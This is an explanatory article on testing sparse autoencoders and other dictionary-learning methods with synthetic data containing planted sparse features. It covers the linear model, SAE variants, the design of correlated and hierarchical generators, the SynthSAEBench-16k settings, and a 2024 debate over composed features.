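# Testing dictionary learning on synthetic data with planted sparse features

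## What a planted-feature test is

A planted-feature test checks whether a method for finding hidden structure in data finds the structure that is there. The experimenter chooses a set of directions, builds many vectors by adding up a few of those directions at a time, and gives the method only the vectors. The experimenter then compares the directions the method returns with the original ones. The methods tested come from dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions (a dictionary) such that each vector in a data set can be rebuilt from only a few of them. Most current tests concern the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that researchers use to take apart the internal activity of language models.

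A language model turns text into activations, which are long vectors of numbers passed from layer to layer. Many interpretability researchers think each vector is a sum of features, which are directions that each represent one concept. Nobody has a list of any language model's true features to check an SAE's results against. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer language model and spent some time looking for a simple number, comparable to the test loss of an ordinary network, that they could use to judge whether the method was working, but they found nothing satisfactory.

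Reconstruction accuracy, the obvious measure of whether an SAE has found the true features, can be badly misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions. Three kinds of SAE captured 67 to 73 per cent of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. On a real model, an experimenter would have seen only the variance captured, because the true features are unknown.

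### The linear model

Nearly all planted-feature tests build their data from the same equation:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i d_i + b$$

$x$ is one synthetic vector with $D$ dimensions. Each $d_i$ is a planted feature, a unit vector that the experimenter chose. The coefficient $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in $x$, and is zero for most features. A feature with a nonzero coefficient is active, or fires, and the average number of active features per vector is the true L0. The constant offset $b$ is optional. Bricken and colleagues wrote the same equation for real activations, but with approximate equality.

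The interesting case has more features than dimensions, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. At most $D$ directions can be perpendicular to one another in $D$ dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, and an active feature then looks like slight activity in the features it overlaps with. Sparsity keeps this interference tolerable because few features are active at once.

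An example with three features in two dimensions shows the structure that dictionary learning relies on. Suppose the planted directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$, and each feature fires independently with probability 0.1 and varying strength. Then 72.9 per cent of the vectors are zero, 24.3 per cent contain one feature, 2.7 per cent contain two and 0.1 per cent contain all three. About nine in ten of the nonzero vectors lie exactly on one of three rays from the origin, so a plot of the data shows the planted directions. If each feature fires half the time instead, only 43 per cent of the nonzero vectors lie on the rays, and the rest scatter over the plane between them.

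The same example shows why the method needs a preference for few active features. The three directions add up to zero, so the vector $2d_1$ also equals $3d_1 + d_2 + d_3$, $4d_1 + 2d_2 + 2d_3$, and infinitely many other combinations. Only $2d_1$ uses a single feature. But sparsity alone is not always enough. The vector $d_1 + d_2$ equals $-d_3$, so a method that allowed negative coefficients would represent it with one feature instead of the true two. Requiring nonnegative coefficients prevents this.

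A good score on planted features is limited evidence that an SAE will work on a language model, because real activations may not obey the linear model. A bad score is easier to interpret. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built from large sets of planted features, describes such data as a controlled lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails where the linear model holds by construction is unlikely to work on a language model.

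### Sparse autoencoders and their variants

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce its input. Its hidden units are called latents, and their number is the width. The encoder computes the latent activations $f$ and the decoder turns them back into a vector $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec} f + b_{dec}$$

The function $\sigma$ makes the activations sparse and non-negative. In the simplest case it is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Each latent owns one row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ and one column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$. The columns are the learned dictionary, and it is these that a test compares with the planted features. The biases $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

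$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction loss, $S$ is a penalty on activations that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Some SAEs add a third term to revive dead latents, those that have stopped activating.

In the earlier triangle example, suppose an SAE has three latents, no biases, and encoder rows and decoder columns that both equal the planted directions. For the input $2d_1$, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU leaves 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns $2d_1$ exactly. The training loss doesn't include the planted directions, so if the SAE learns them, it does so because they happen to allow sparse reconstruction with low loss.

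The variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The standard, or L1, SAE takes $S$ to be the sum of the latent activations. Its decoder columns need a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that the penalty also biases all activations toward zero, because it grows with the size of each one. Their alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input, so the experimenter sets L0, the average number of active latents, directly.

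TopK gives every input the same number of active latents, whether it contains one feature or ten. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a whole batch instead, keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across $n$ inputs. Suppose $k$ is 1 and two inputs produce activations of (5, 4, 0) and (2, 1, 0). TopK keeps the 5 and the 2, while BatchTopK keeps the 5 and the 4, both from the first input, and leaves the second with no active latents. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that the activations for one input do not depend on the others in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

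A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any activation below it to zero. Its penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their sizes. The experimenter cannot fix its L0 in advance and has to tune $\lambda$ to reach a target. A Matryoshka SAE nests several dictionaries inside one another. The first few latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, and so must each larger group that includes them, up to the full width. This pushes common, general features into the early latents. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and does the same with what is left, for $k$ steps in total.

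Matching pursuit is an old technique, and many dictionary learning algorithms predate the SAE. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classical algorithms but preferred the SAE, a simpler network, partly because it can be trained on billions of vectors. They also worried that the classical algorithms might be too strong and extract features that the language model itself could not read out from its activations.

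### From sparse coding to language models

Tests on planted components date back to the start of modern sparse coding, the branch of dictionary learning that began as a theory of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field modelled small image patches as sums of a few elements from a larger set, to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places and angles. They applied their learning rule to photographs of natural scenes and to three artificial sets of images, one composed of single pixels, one of striped gratings and one of Gabor functions, which are small striped patches that overlap one another. Starting from random elements, the algorithm recovered the components of all three artificial sets. Their longer paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focuses on codes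 with more elements than the input has dimensions, a situation now known as superposition.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, ran a recovery test much like those used today. They drew 50 random directions in 20 dimensions and made 1,500 vectors, each a combination of three directions with random coefficients, at three levels of added noise and with none. They then ran their new algorithm and two older ones on the same data. A planted direction counted as found if a learned direction lay within a distance of 0.01 of it. They repeated the trial 50 times at each noise level. K-SVD did best, but they reported that one of its rivals came closer when they planted a smaller dictionary, for instance 30 directions, and ran the algorithms longer.

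Theorists wanted to know when recovery is possible, and for that they needed to specify exactly how the coefficients are generated. They usually chose the Bernoulli-Gaussian model. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) defines it as follows: each coefficient is independently drawn from a standard normal distribution with probability $\theta$, and is zero otherwise. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, analysed an L1 criterion under this model for dictionaries with exactly as many directions as dimensions. They proved that if the directions overlap little enough, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum of the criterion, given a number of samples only slightly more than proportional to the number of directions. The theorem does not cover superposition, which requires more directions than dimensions. The coefficient model is still used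 without that restriction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their generator as an extension of it with coefficients that cannot be negative.

Elhage and colleagues connected this literature to neural networks in September 2022. They proposed three ways of dealing with superposition, one of which was to train a network as usual and then search its activations for an overcomplete set of directions. They noted that this search is a fairly standard sparse coding problem. The first test of an SAE on planted features followed that December, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. The researchers had thought it plausible that an SAE would learn directions that reconstructed the data well but didn't match the planted features. They were slightly surprised to find that the decoder came close to the planted features.

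Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, cited that result as empirical evidence that an L1 penalty can recover the features behind the data, and went on to train SAEs on real language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later planted 32 features per dimension, compared with Conjecture's two, and three of its four kinds of SAE behaved as the Conjecture researchers had first feared. The fourth, TopK, recovered nearly everything in one of the two data sets. Success in one planted setting is therefore weak evidence that a method will succeed in another.

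### Two ways to plant features

In all the recovery tests described so far, the experimenter chose the directions and added them up. *Toy Models of Superposition* offers a second design, in which a small trained network turns the planted inputs into the vectors under study. The experimenter draws a sparse list of feature values $c$, each zero with a set probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix $W$ to get a shorter hidden vector $h = Wc$, then computes an approximation of the original list as $\text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error, with more weight on the features the experimenter marked as important. The experimenter can then train an SAE on the hidden vectors.

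The product $Wc$ is the sum of the columns of $W$, with the $i$-th column multiplied by $c_i$. The hidden vectors therefore follow the same linear model as before, with the columns of $W$ as the true directions. Here, though, training sets these directions, and the experimenter reads them from $W$ afterward.

The feature directions are far from random. With three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle of the earlier example. With five sparse features, Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon. Two features in one dimension can end up as opposites, $+1$ and $-1$. When both fire at equal strength, they cancel and the hidden vector is zero, so no dictionary can distinguish this case from one in which no feature fired.

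The network may also leave some features out. When Elhage and colleagues trained on dense inputs, the network represented only as many features as it had hidden dimensions. A feature whose column in $W$ has a length near zero has almost no effect on the hidden vectors, so the experimenter should check the column lengths before concluding that an SAE has missed a feature.

An advantage of the trained design is that its superposition is learned, as it presumably is in a language model. It is less clear whether the particular shapes carry over, and Elhage and colleagues called the geometry one of the more uncertain parts of their results. Direct summation lets the experimenter control the overlap between features, their frequency and their strength separately, and it needs no preliminary training run. It is the usual design in SAE research. For example, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses it with dictionaries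 of 3,072 to 12,288 directions, up to 16 times the dimension of the data.

### The order of steps

With direct summation, a full test runs as follows.

1. Choose the number of dimensions, the planted directions, and how often and how strongly each feature fires. Generate the vectors, at first with features that fire independently.
2. Check that the data single out the planted dictionary. If another set of directions explains the vectors just as well, a low score says nothing against the method.
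3. Choose the width and the sparsity level of the SAE, and train it on the vectors alone.
4. Match the learned directions to the planted ones and score the agreement. The matching is necessary because the latents come out in arbitrary order.
5. Repeat the training with several seeds, the numbers that fix the random initialisation and the order of the data.
6. Add correlation between features, and then hierarchy, in which a specific feature fires only when a more general one does. Change one property at a time, so that any drop in the score has a single possible cause.

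## Generating the data

To generate data from the linear model, the experimenter fixes the directions $d_i$ and the offset $b$ once and draws new coefficients $c_i$ for every vector. In the simplest generators, each feature fires independently, at a set rate and with a random strength. Larger generators also make features fire together or depend on one another, because real activations have such structure. *Evaluating synthetic activations composed of SAE latents*, a 2024 project at London AI Safety Research Labs, built artificial activations by summing a "bag of SAE latents" with no internal structure. Pushing a language model's activations towards these artificial ones affected the model differently than pushing them towards real activations.

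### Directions and their overlap

The usual way to make a direction is to draw $D$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide the vector by its length, which makes every direction equally likely. Two such vectors are nearly perpendicular when $D$ is large. Their cosine averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.036 in 768.

A feature with thousands of neighbours will still overlap more strongly with a few of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the mean max absolute cosine among the planted directions:

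$$\rho_{mm} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \neq i} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

$\rho_{mm}$ is the average, over all planted features, of each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other planted feature. It is 0 when all directions are perpendicular. In the triangle example, every pair of directions has a cosine of −0.5, so $\rho_{mm}$ is 0.5.

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a value of about 0.15. They also print an approximation, $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$, which gives only 0.11. The approximation lacks a factor of 2 under the root. To see this, note that the cosine of two random directions is close to normally distributed with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{D}$, so it exceeds $t$ in absolute value with a probability of roughly $e^{-Dt^2/2}$. The largest of about $N$ cosines should lie near the value of $t$ that only one of them is expected to exceed:

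$$N e^{-Dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{D}} \approx 0.16$$

A typical feature has about 30 neighbours with an overlap larger than 0.11, so 0.11 cannot be its maximum overlap. The corrected formula gives a slightly high value because $e^{-Dt^2/2}$ overestimates how often large cosines occur. Using the exact normal probabilities gives 0.15, which matches the reported value.

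The overlap depends more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features, which is inside a logarithm in the formula. Going from 16,384 features to a million raises the estimate only from 0.16 to 0.19, while cutting the dimensions to a quarter doubles it. This is why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can compare their benchmark to a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, which has three times as many dimensions as the benchmark. The features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* are much more crowded, with 3,200 in only 100 dimensions, and the same calculation gives a $\rho_{mm}$ of about 0.36.

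An experimenter can reduce the overlap by adjusting the directions before generating any data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use gradient descent on the sum of squared cosines over all pairs, then rescale every vector to unit length. In their trials this lowered $\rho_{mm}$ by 10 to 20 per cent, with smaller reductions when there were more features. The sum of squares can fall only slightly once features far outnumber dimensions. The squared cosines of any $N$ unit vectors, counting each vector's cosine of 1 with itself, add up to at least $N^2/D$, and random vectors are already close to that minimum. For the benchmark's 16,384 directions, the sum over distinct pairs can fall by at most 5 per cent.

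Adjusting the feature directions reduces overlap more when there are fewer features. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) plant 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and adjust their directions until no two have a cosine above 0.1. Among random directions, the largest cosine would be about 0.17. The paper limits only positive cosines. Negative cosines do less harm because coefficients are never negative, so a pair with a negative cosine cannot make an inactive feature look active.

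For small tests, experimenters can avoid superposition. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, a guide to the SAELens software library, starts with 16 perpendicular features in 32 dimensions, so any failure must come from something other than overlap between features.

### How often features fire

The simplest choice is to have every feature fire at the same rate. In the constant version of the *Sanity Checks* data, each of the 3,200 features fires with probability 0.00625, for a true L0 of 20. Tang and colleagues use a rate of 0.01 for each of their 1,000 features, for a true L0 of 10. A constant rate gives the method equally many examples of every feature, so frequency cannot explain differences in recovery.

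The latents of SAEs trained on language models vary widely in how often they fire, and real features probably do too. The second version of the *Sanity Checks* data imitates this by drawing each feature's rate from a log-uniform distribution between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$, so every tenfold range within those limits is equally likely. The most common features fire in about 6 per cent of vectors, the rarest in about one in 300,000, and half in fewer than one in 2,200. The true L0 is still about 20, but a minority of features accounts for most of the activity.

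The SAELens library also offers rates that fall linearly from the first feature to the last, and Zipfian rates, in which the $i$-th most common feature fires at a rate proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ concentrates the activity in fewer features. Whatever the distribution, the experimenter should multiply the lowest rate by the number of training vectors to estimate how often the rarest feature will appear. A feature that fires once in 300,000 vectors appears only about three times in a million, and no method could be expected to learn it from so few examples.

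When features fire independently, the number active in each vector varies. With 3,200 features and a true L0 of 20, most vectors have between 11 and 29 active features. Some generators fix the number instead. The K-SVD test used exactly three directions per vector. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) also give every synthetic vector the same number of active features in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. A fixed number suits a TopK SAE, so comparing architectures on such data may favour it.

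### How strongly they fire, and the offset

Once a feature fires, the generator draws its strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a rectified Gaussian:

$$c_i = z_i \cdot \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ fires and 0 otherwise, $\epsilon_i$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each feature has its own mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$. The ReLU prevents negative strengths, but it can also set the strength of a firing feature to zero. This happens in about 16 per cent of firings if $\mu_i = \sigma_i$, and in half of them if $\mu_i = 0$. The feature's real firing rate is then lower than the one the experimenter set. The benchmark avoids this with means of 4 to 5 and spreads that are mostly below 1.

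Other distributions produce only positive strengths. *Sanity Checks* uses log-normal strengths, which have a median of 1 and a longer tail above it than below. Tang and colleagues use a shifted exponential, which adds an exponentially distributed amount to a fixed minimum, so weak firings are common and strong ones are rare. Simon and colleagues use a shifted half-normal. The guide from Decode Research also includes constant strengths, which let the experimenter rule out variation in strength as a cause of failure.

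The difficulty depends on how strong a firing is compared with the interference from other features. Suppose each feature is read off by taking the dot product of the data vector with the feature's direction. An inactive feature should give zero, but each active feature adds a small random amount. With $k$ active features of strength $c$ in $D$ dimensions, the readings of inactive features have a standard deviation of about $c\sqrt{k/D}$. In the SynthSAEBench data, with 34 active features of strength about 4.5 in 768 dimensions, this is about 0.95, so a true firing stands out clearly. In the *Sanity Checks* data, with 20 active features of strength 1 in 100 dimensions, it is 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features then give a reading of at least 1, which is twice the number of active features.

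The offset $b$ is included because real activations are often not centred on zero. Simon and colleagues found that a large offset can kill latents before training begins. A latent's pre-activation is the sum of a constant part, which is the dot product of its encoder weights with the mean activation, and a part that varies with the input. If one dimension is always near 1,000 and a latent's weight for it is −0.01, the constant part is about −10. If the other dimensions vary only by about 1, no input will bring the total above zero.

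They measure the problem by $\gamma$, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. For an untrained SAE tested on 100,000 vectors, they derive that the ReLU permanently silences a share $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$ of the latents, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This share is almost zero at $\gamma = 1$, 20 per cent at 5 and 39 per cent at 15, roughly the level they found in the protein model AlphaFold3. Experiments on synthetic activations with one dominant dimension closely matched this formula. Subtracting the mean from the data before training removes the effect.

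SynthSAEBench has an offset of length 0.5, while its activations have an average length of 28. Because strengths are never negative, the features also contribute to the mean, and the frequent ones contribute much more than the offset does. Even so, the configured rates and strengths imply a $\gamma$ of only about 0.2, so dead latents on this benchmark must have some other cause. Studying the effect of an offset would require planting a much larger one.

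### Correlated firing

Features in a language model presumably fire together when their concepts appear together in text. To imitate this, the generator needs a set of yes-or-no firings that are correlated but still have the intended rates. The standard solution is a Gaussian copula: draw correlated normal numbers, one per feature, and let a feature fire if its number is high enough. Emrich and Piedmonte proposed this for binary data in 1991, as *Generation of Multivariate Discrete Data* (2026) recounts. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso,

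$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad z_i = 1 \text{ if } g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i), \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where $\Sigma$ is a correlation matrix and $p_i$ is the intended rate. The threshold $\Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$ is the value that a standard normal number exceeds with probability $p_i$. Each feature therefore fires at its intended rate whatever the correlations are.

Take two features that each fire in 10 per cent of vectors, so that both thresholds are 1.28. Build each $g$ from a number $\epsilon$ that the features share and a number $\eta$ of its own:

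$$g_1 = 0.707\,\epsilon + 0.707\,\eta_1, \qquad g_2 = 0.707\,\epsilon + 0.707\,\eta_2$$

Both $g_1$ and $g_2$ have variance $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, and their correlation is 0.5, the product of their weights on $\epsilon$. Suppose the draws are $\epsilon = 1.2$, $\eta_1 = 0.9$ and $\eta_2 = 0.7$. Then $g_1 = 1.48$ and $g_2 = 1.34$, so both features fire, although neither would have fired if $g_1$ and $g_2$ were just $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$.

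The correlation between the firings is not 0.5. The bivariate normal distribution gives a probability of 0.032 that both numbers exceed 1.28, compared with 0.01 for independent features. The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is

$$\frac{P(\text{both}) - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}},$$

which here is $0.022/0.09$, or 0.25. The gap widens as features become rarer. With the same $\Sigma$, two features that fire half the time have a correlation of 0.33, and two that fire in 1 per cent of vectors have a correlation of 0.12. Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*, warn against the common shortcut of putting the desired correlation straight into $\Sigma$. The experimenter should instead solve for the entry that produces it. To get a correlation of 0.5 between the two 10 per cent features, that entry has to be about 0.79.

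Some target correlations are impossible. Two features that each fire in 10 per cent of vectors cannot have a correlation below −0.11, which they reach when they never fire together. For two 1 per cent features the limit is −0.01, so rare features can hardly be anticorrelated. *On parametric families for sampling binary data with specified mean and correlation* (2011) points out that with three or more features, even if every pair has a solution, the resulting Gaussian correlations may not form a valid correlation matrix. Wong and Ben Chaouch show that in this case no Gaussian threshold method can produce the requested correlations exactly, even if some other distribution can.

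Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid the problem by generating $\Sigma$ at random in a form that is always valid:

$$\Sigma = FF^\top + \text{diag}(\delta), \qquad g = F\epsilon + \sqrt{\delta} \odot \eta$$

This is the two-feature construction on a larger scale. $F$ has one row per feature and $r$ columns, each representing one shared influence. In the two-feature example, $F$ was a single column with two entries of 0.707. The vector $\epsilon$ now holds $r$ shared numbers, $\eta$ holds one private number per feature, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Setting $\delta_i = 1 - \sum_j F_{ij}^2$ keeps the variance of every $g_i$ at 1, so the thresholds give the right rates. The low rank also saves memory. A full correlation matrix for 16,384 features has 268 million entries, while $F$ with 25 columns has about 410,000.

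The entries of $F$ are normal random numbers multiplied by a correlation scale $s$. With the benchmark's values of $s = 0.1$ and $r = 25$, the correlation between two entries of $g$ has a typical size of $s^2\sqrt{r}$, or 0.05, and can be positive or negative. Thresholding makes the correlation between the features' firings even smaller. If two entries have a correlation of +0.05 and each feature fires in 1 per cent of vectors, the features fire together 1.4 times in 10,000 vectors, compared with once if they were independent, and the correlation between their firings is 0.004. Most of the dependence that matters in this benchmark comes from the hierarchy.

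### Hierarchy

Many concepts are special cases of others. For example, a golden retriever is a dog, and a dog is an animal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange features in trees and apply up to three rules after the first round of firings.

1. A child stays active only if its parent is active. Otherwise the generator sets its coefficient to zero.
2. If siblings are mutually exclusive and more than one is active, the generator picks one at random and switches off the others. This imitates alternatives such as "dog" and "bird".
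3. Optionally, the generator multiplies the child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's mean. If "dog" fires at 6 and its mean is 5, a "golden retriever" drawn at 4 becomes 4.8. The child's average strength stays the same, but the two strengths now rise and fall together.

The first rule alone creates a strong correlation between parent and child features. If a child fires in 5 per cent of vectors, its parent fires in 20 per cent, and the child never fires without the parent, the correlation is 0.46, the highest possible at those rates.

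The rules also lower the firing rates. Suppose the experimenter wants "dog" to fire in 20 per cent of vectors and "golden retriever" in 5 per cent. If the generator draws both independently at those rates, the child stays on only when the parent also fires, which happens in $0.05 \times 0.2$, or 1 per cent, of vectors. To correct for this, the generator divides the child's rate by the parent's and draws the child at $0.05/0.2 = 0.25$. After the first rule, the child then fires in 5 per cent of vectors, as intended. In deeper trees, each feature needs correcting only for its immediate parent, because the parent's own rate is already right.

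Exclusive siblings need a second correction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso multiply the child's drawing rate by $1 + \sum_j p_j/p_P$, where the sum runs over the child's siblings and $p_P$ is the parent's rate. If the example had a second breed, also intended to fire in 5 per cent of vectors, each breed would be removed in half of the cases where both are drawn. Without the correction, each would fire in 4.4 per cent of vectors. The factor is 1.25, which raises the drawing rate to 0.3125 and the final rate to 5.3 per cent. The result is too high because the factor assumes the child is removed every time both are drawn, not half the time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the correction as approximate and note that it also assumes siblings fire independently before the rules apply.

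No correction can produce the intended firing rates if they contradict each other. If four mutually exclusive breeds each fire in 6 per cent of vectors, "dog" must fire in at least 24 per cent, but it fires in only 20 per cent. Decode Research warns that full compensation may be impossible with mutually exclusive children. An experimenter should therefore count firings in a large sample and use the measured rates and true L0 instead of the configured values.

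### The SynthSAEBench-16k configuration

SynthSAEBench-16k is the standard data set of the benchmark, and it combines all of these steps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish both the finished generator and the code that builds it, with these settings:

| Part of the generator | Setting |
|---|---|
| Size | 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions |
| Directions | Random unit vectors, 100 steps of orthogonalisation at a learning rate of 0.0003; $\rho_{mm}$ about 0.15 |
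| Firing rates | Zipfian, exponent 0.5, from 0.4 down to 0.0005 |
| Strengths | Rectified Gaussian; means fall linearly from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest; spreads are absolute values of normal draws with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 |
| Correlation | Random low-rank matrix, rank 25, scale 0.1 |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees, four children per parent, three levels below the root; 10,880 features in total |
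| Hierarchy rules | All siblings mutually exclusive; child strengths scaled by the parent; rates corrected |
| Offset | Random direction, length 0.5 |
| True L0 | About 34 |

The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with 1 root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. That makes 85 features per tree and 10,880 in total. The remaining 5,504 features belong to no tree.

The true L0 is 34, although the configured rates add up to about 59, because many of those rates are unattainable when siblings are exclusive. The 128 roots are the most frequent features, and on average 8.2 of them are active per vector. The configured rates of their 512 children add up to 9.9, but each active root can have only one active child, so the average number of active children cannot exceed 8.2. The same limit applies at the two lower levels, where the configured rates add up to about 16 and 21. The benchmark's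 rates are therefore only loosely Zipfian after the rules are applied.

The generator also ties frequency to hierarchy by filling the trees with the most frequent features first, level by level, and leaving the rarest outside. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, and the 4,096 most frequent features, which have a true L0 of about 25, all belong to trees. An SAE of that width will therefore probably learn few features without a parent or children. If it scores low on the standard data, the experimenter has to turn the hierarchy off and train again to find out whether hierarchy or some other property caused the low score.

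Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched one property, the length of the activations, to a real model. The lengths have an average of 28 and a standard deviation of 5, like those at layer 10 of the small language model Pythia-160M. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of correlation, hierarchy or superposition. The published code lets other researchers change any of these settings and check whether a result still holds.

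The generator is fast enough to produce new vectors throughout training, so there is no need to store a data set. On one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, the standard generator makes about 300,000 vectors per second, or 100 million in five minutes. The speed doubles with fewer than 1,000 features. With a million features, it drops to 7,000 vectors per second, and 100 million vectors take four hours. The recommended training run uses 200 million vectors and takes 15 to 20 minutes in all. Even the rarest features outside the trees, which have the lowest configured rate of 0.0005, fire about 100,000 times in such a run.

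## Checking that the data determine the planted features

The data can fail to determine the planted dictionary in two ways. A different set of directions may generate exactly the same vectors, or it may give a lower training loss, in which case even a perfectly trained SAE would learn it instead. A 2024 dispute over an experiment with only four features shows how easily an experimenter can overlook both problems.

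### Why an L1 penalty can reward merging

The experiment tested the argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Demian Till, 2024) that an SAE can lower its L1 penalty by giving a latent to a common combination of features. Suppose an SAE has three latents, features 1 and 2 often fire together, and feature 3 is rare. If the first two directions are perpendicular and both features fire at strength 1, two separate latents have a total activation of 2. One latent pointing along $d_1 + d_2$ has an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, the length of the sum. The SAE may therefore learn feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and the pair, and leave out feature 3.

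Leaving out feature 3 raises the reconstruction loss, so merging lowers the total loss only if feature 3 is rare enough. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and all strengths equal to 1, the composed latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair fires, while the missing latent raises it by about 0.90 each time feature 3 fires. For merging to lower the total loss, the pair must therefore fire more than about 16 times as often as feature 3. A fourth latent would make room for feature 3, but Till expected this to work reliably only if features 1 and 2 fire in fixed proportions. Otherwise the SAE might use the extra latent for another mixture of the two.

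The encoder must also keep the other latents inactive when the pair is active. With $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1)$, encoder rows of (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1) with biases of 0, 0 and −1 do this at strength 1. They fail when strengths vary, because feature 1 alone activates the pair's latent at strength 2. No other weights avoid this problem, because a ReLU latent that is inactive for each feature alone at every strength must have a bias of at most zero and non-positive dot products with both directions, which makes it inactive for the pair as well.

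### The composed-features experiment

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) planted two sets of two features, $x_1, x_2$ and $y_1, y_2$. Each vector contained one feature from each set, and all four combinations were equally common. Following Elhage and colleagues, they trained a small network to compress the four features into two hidden dimensions, then trained SAEs on the hidden vectors. The network placed the two features of each set in opposite directions and the two sets at right angles. After rotation, the planted directions were (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for the first set and (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the second.

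They used three kinds of data, and varied the learning rate and the penalty weight:

- **Pairs with equal strengths.** Both features had the same strength, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The SAEs mostly learned composed latents, which pointed between the planted directions. In one set of five runs, only one SAE found even a single planted feature.
- **Pairs with independent strengths.** The SAEs learned composed latents almost everywhere, and more cleanly than before. A few runs found planted features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with composed latents.
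- **Mostly single features.** Three quarters of the vectors contained one feature and the rest contained a pair. More SAEs found the planted features, but not reliably, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty weight had a consistent effect.

Till proposed an extra penalty on the cosines between decoder directions. Anders and colleagues tried two versions, and neither helped. The four composed directions have the same angles between them as the four planted ones, so a penalty on those angles is the same for both dictionaries. Penalising absolute cosines sometimes made two latents collapse onto one direction. A collapsed latent has absolute cosines of 1, 0 and 0 with the other three, a total of 1. To reach the unused direction, it must pass through a position 45 degrees away, where the total rises to 2.12.

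### Could the data have come from another basis?

Ali, a commenter on the post, objected that the SAE had not failed, because a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes and the training vectors don't show which pair the experimenter chose. Another commenter, Lawrence, thought the problem was worse, because the first two data sets favour the diagonals. Lawrence argued that the diagonals are the principal components of the data (the directions of greatest variance) and that they allow smaller activations.

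Anders conceded that the true features of the first data set were not the ones the post had claimed, and came to doubt that two such sets of features were the best way to study composition. But Anders still thought that learning a different basis would be a problem in a language model, where it might be impossible to recover the original features from the combinations.

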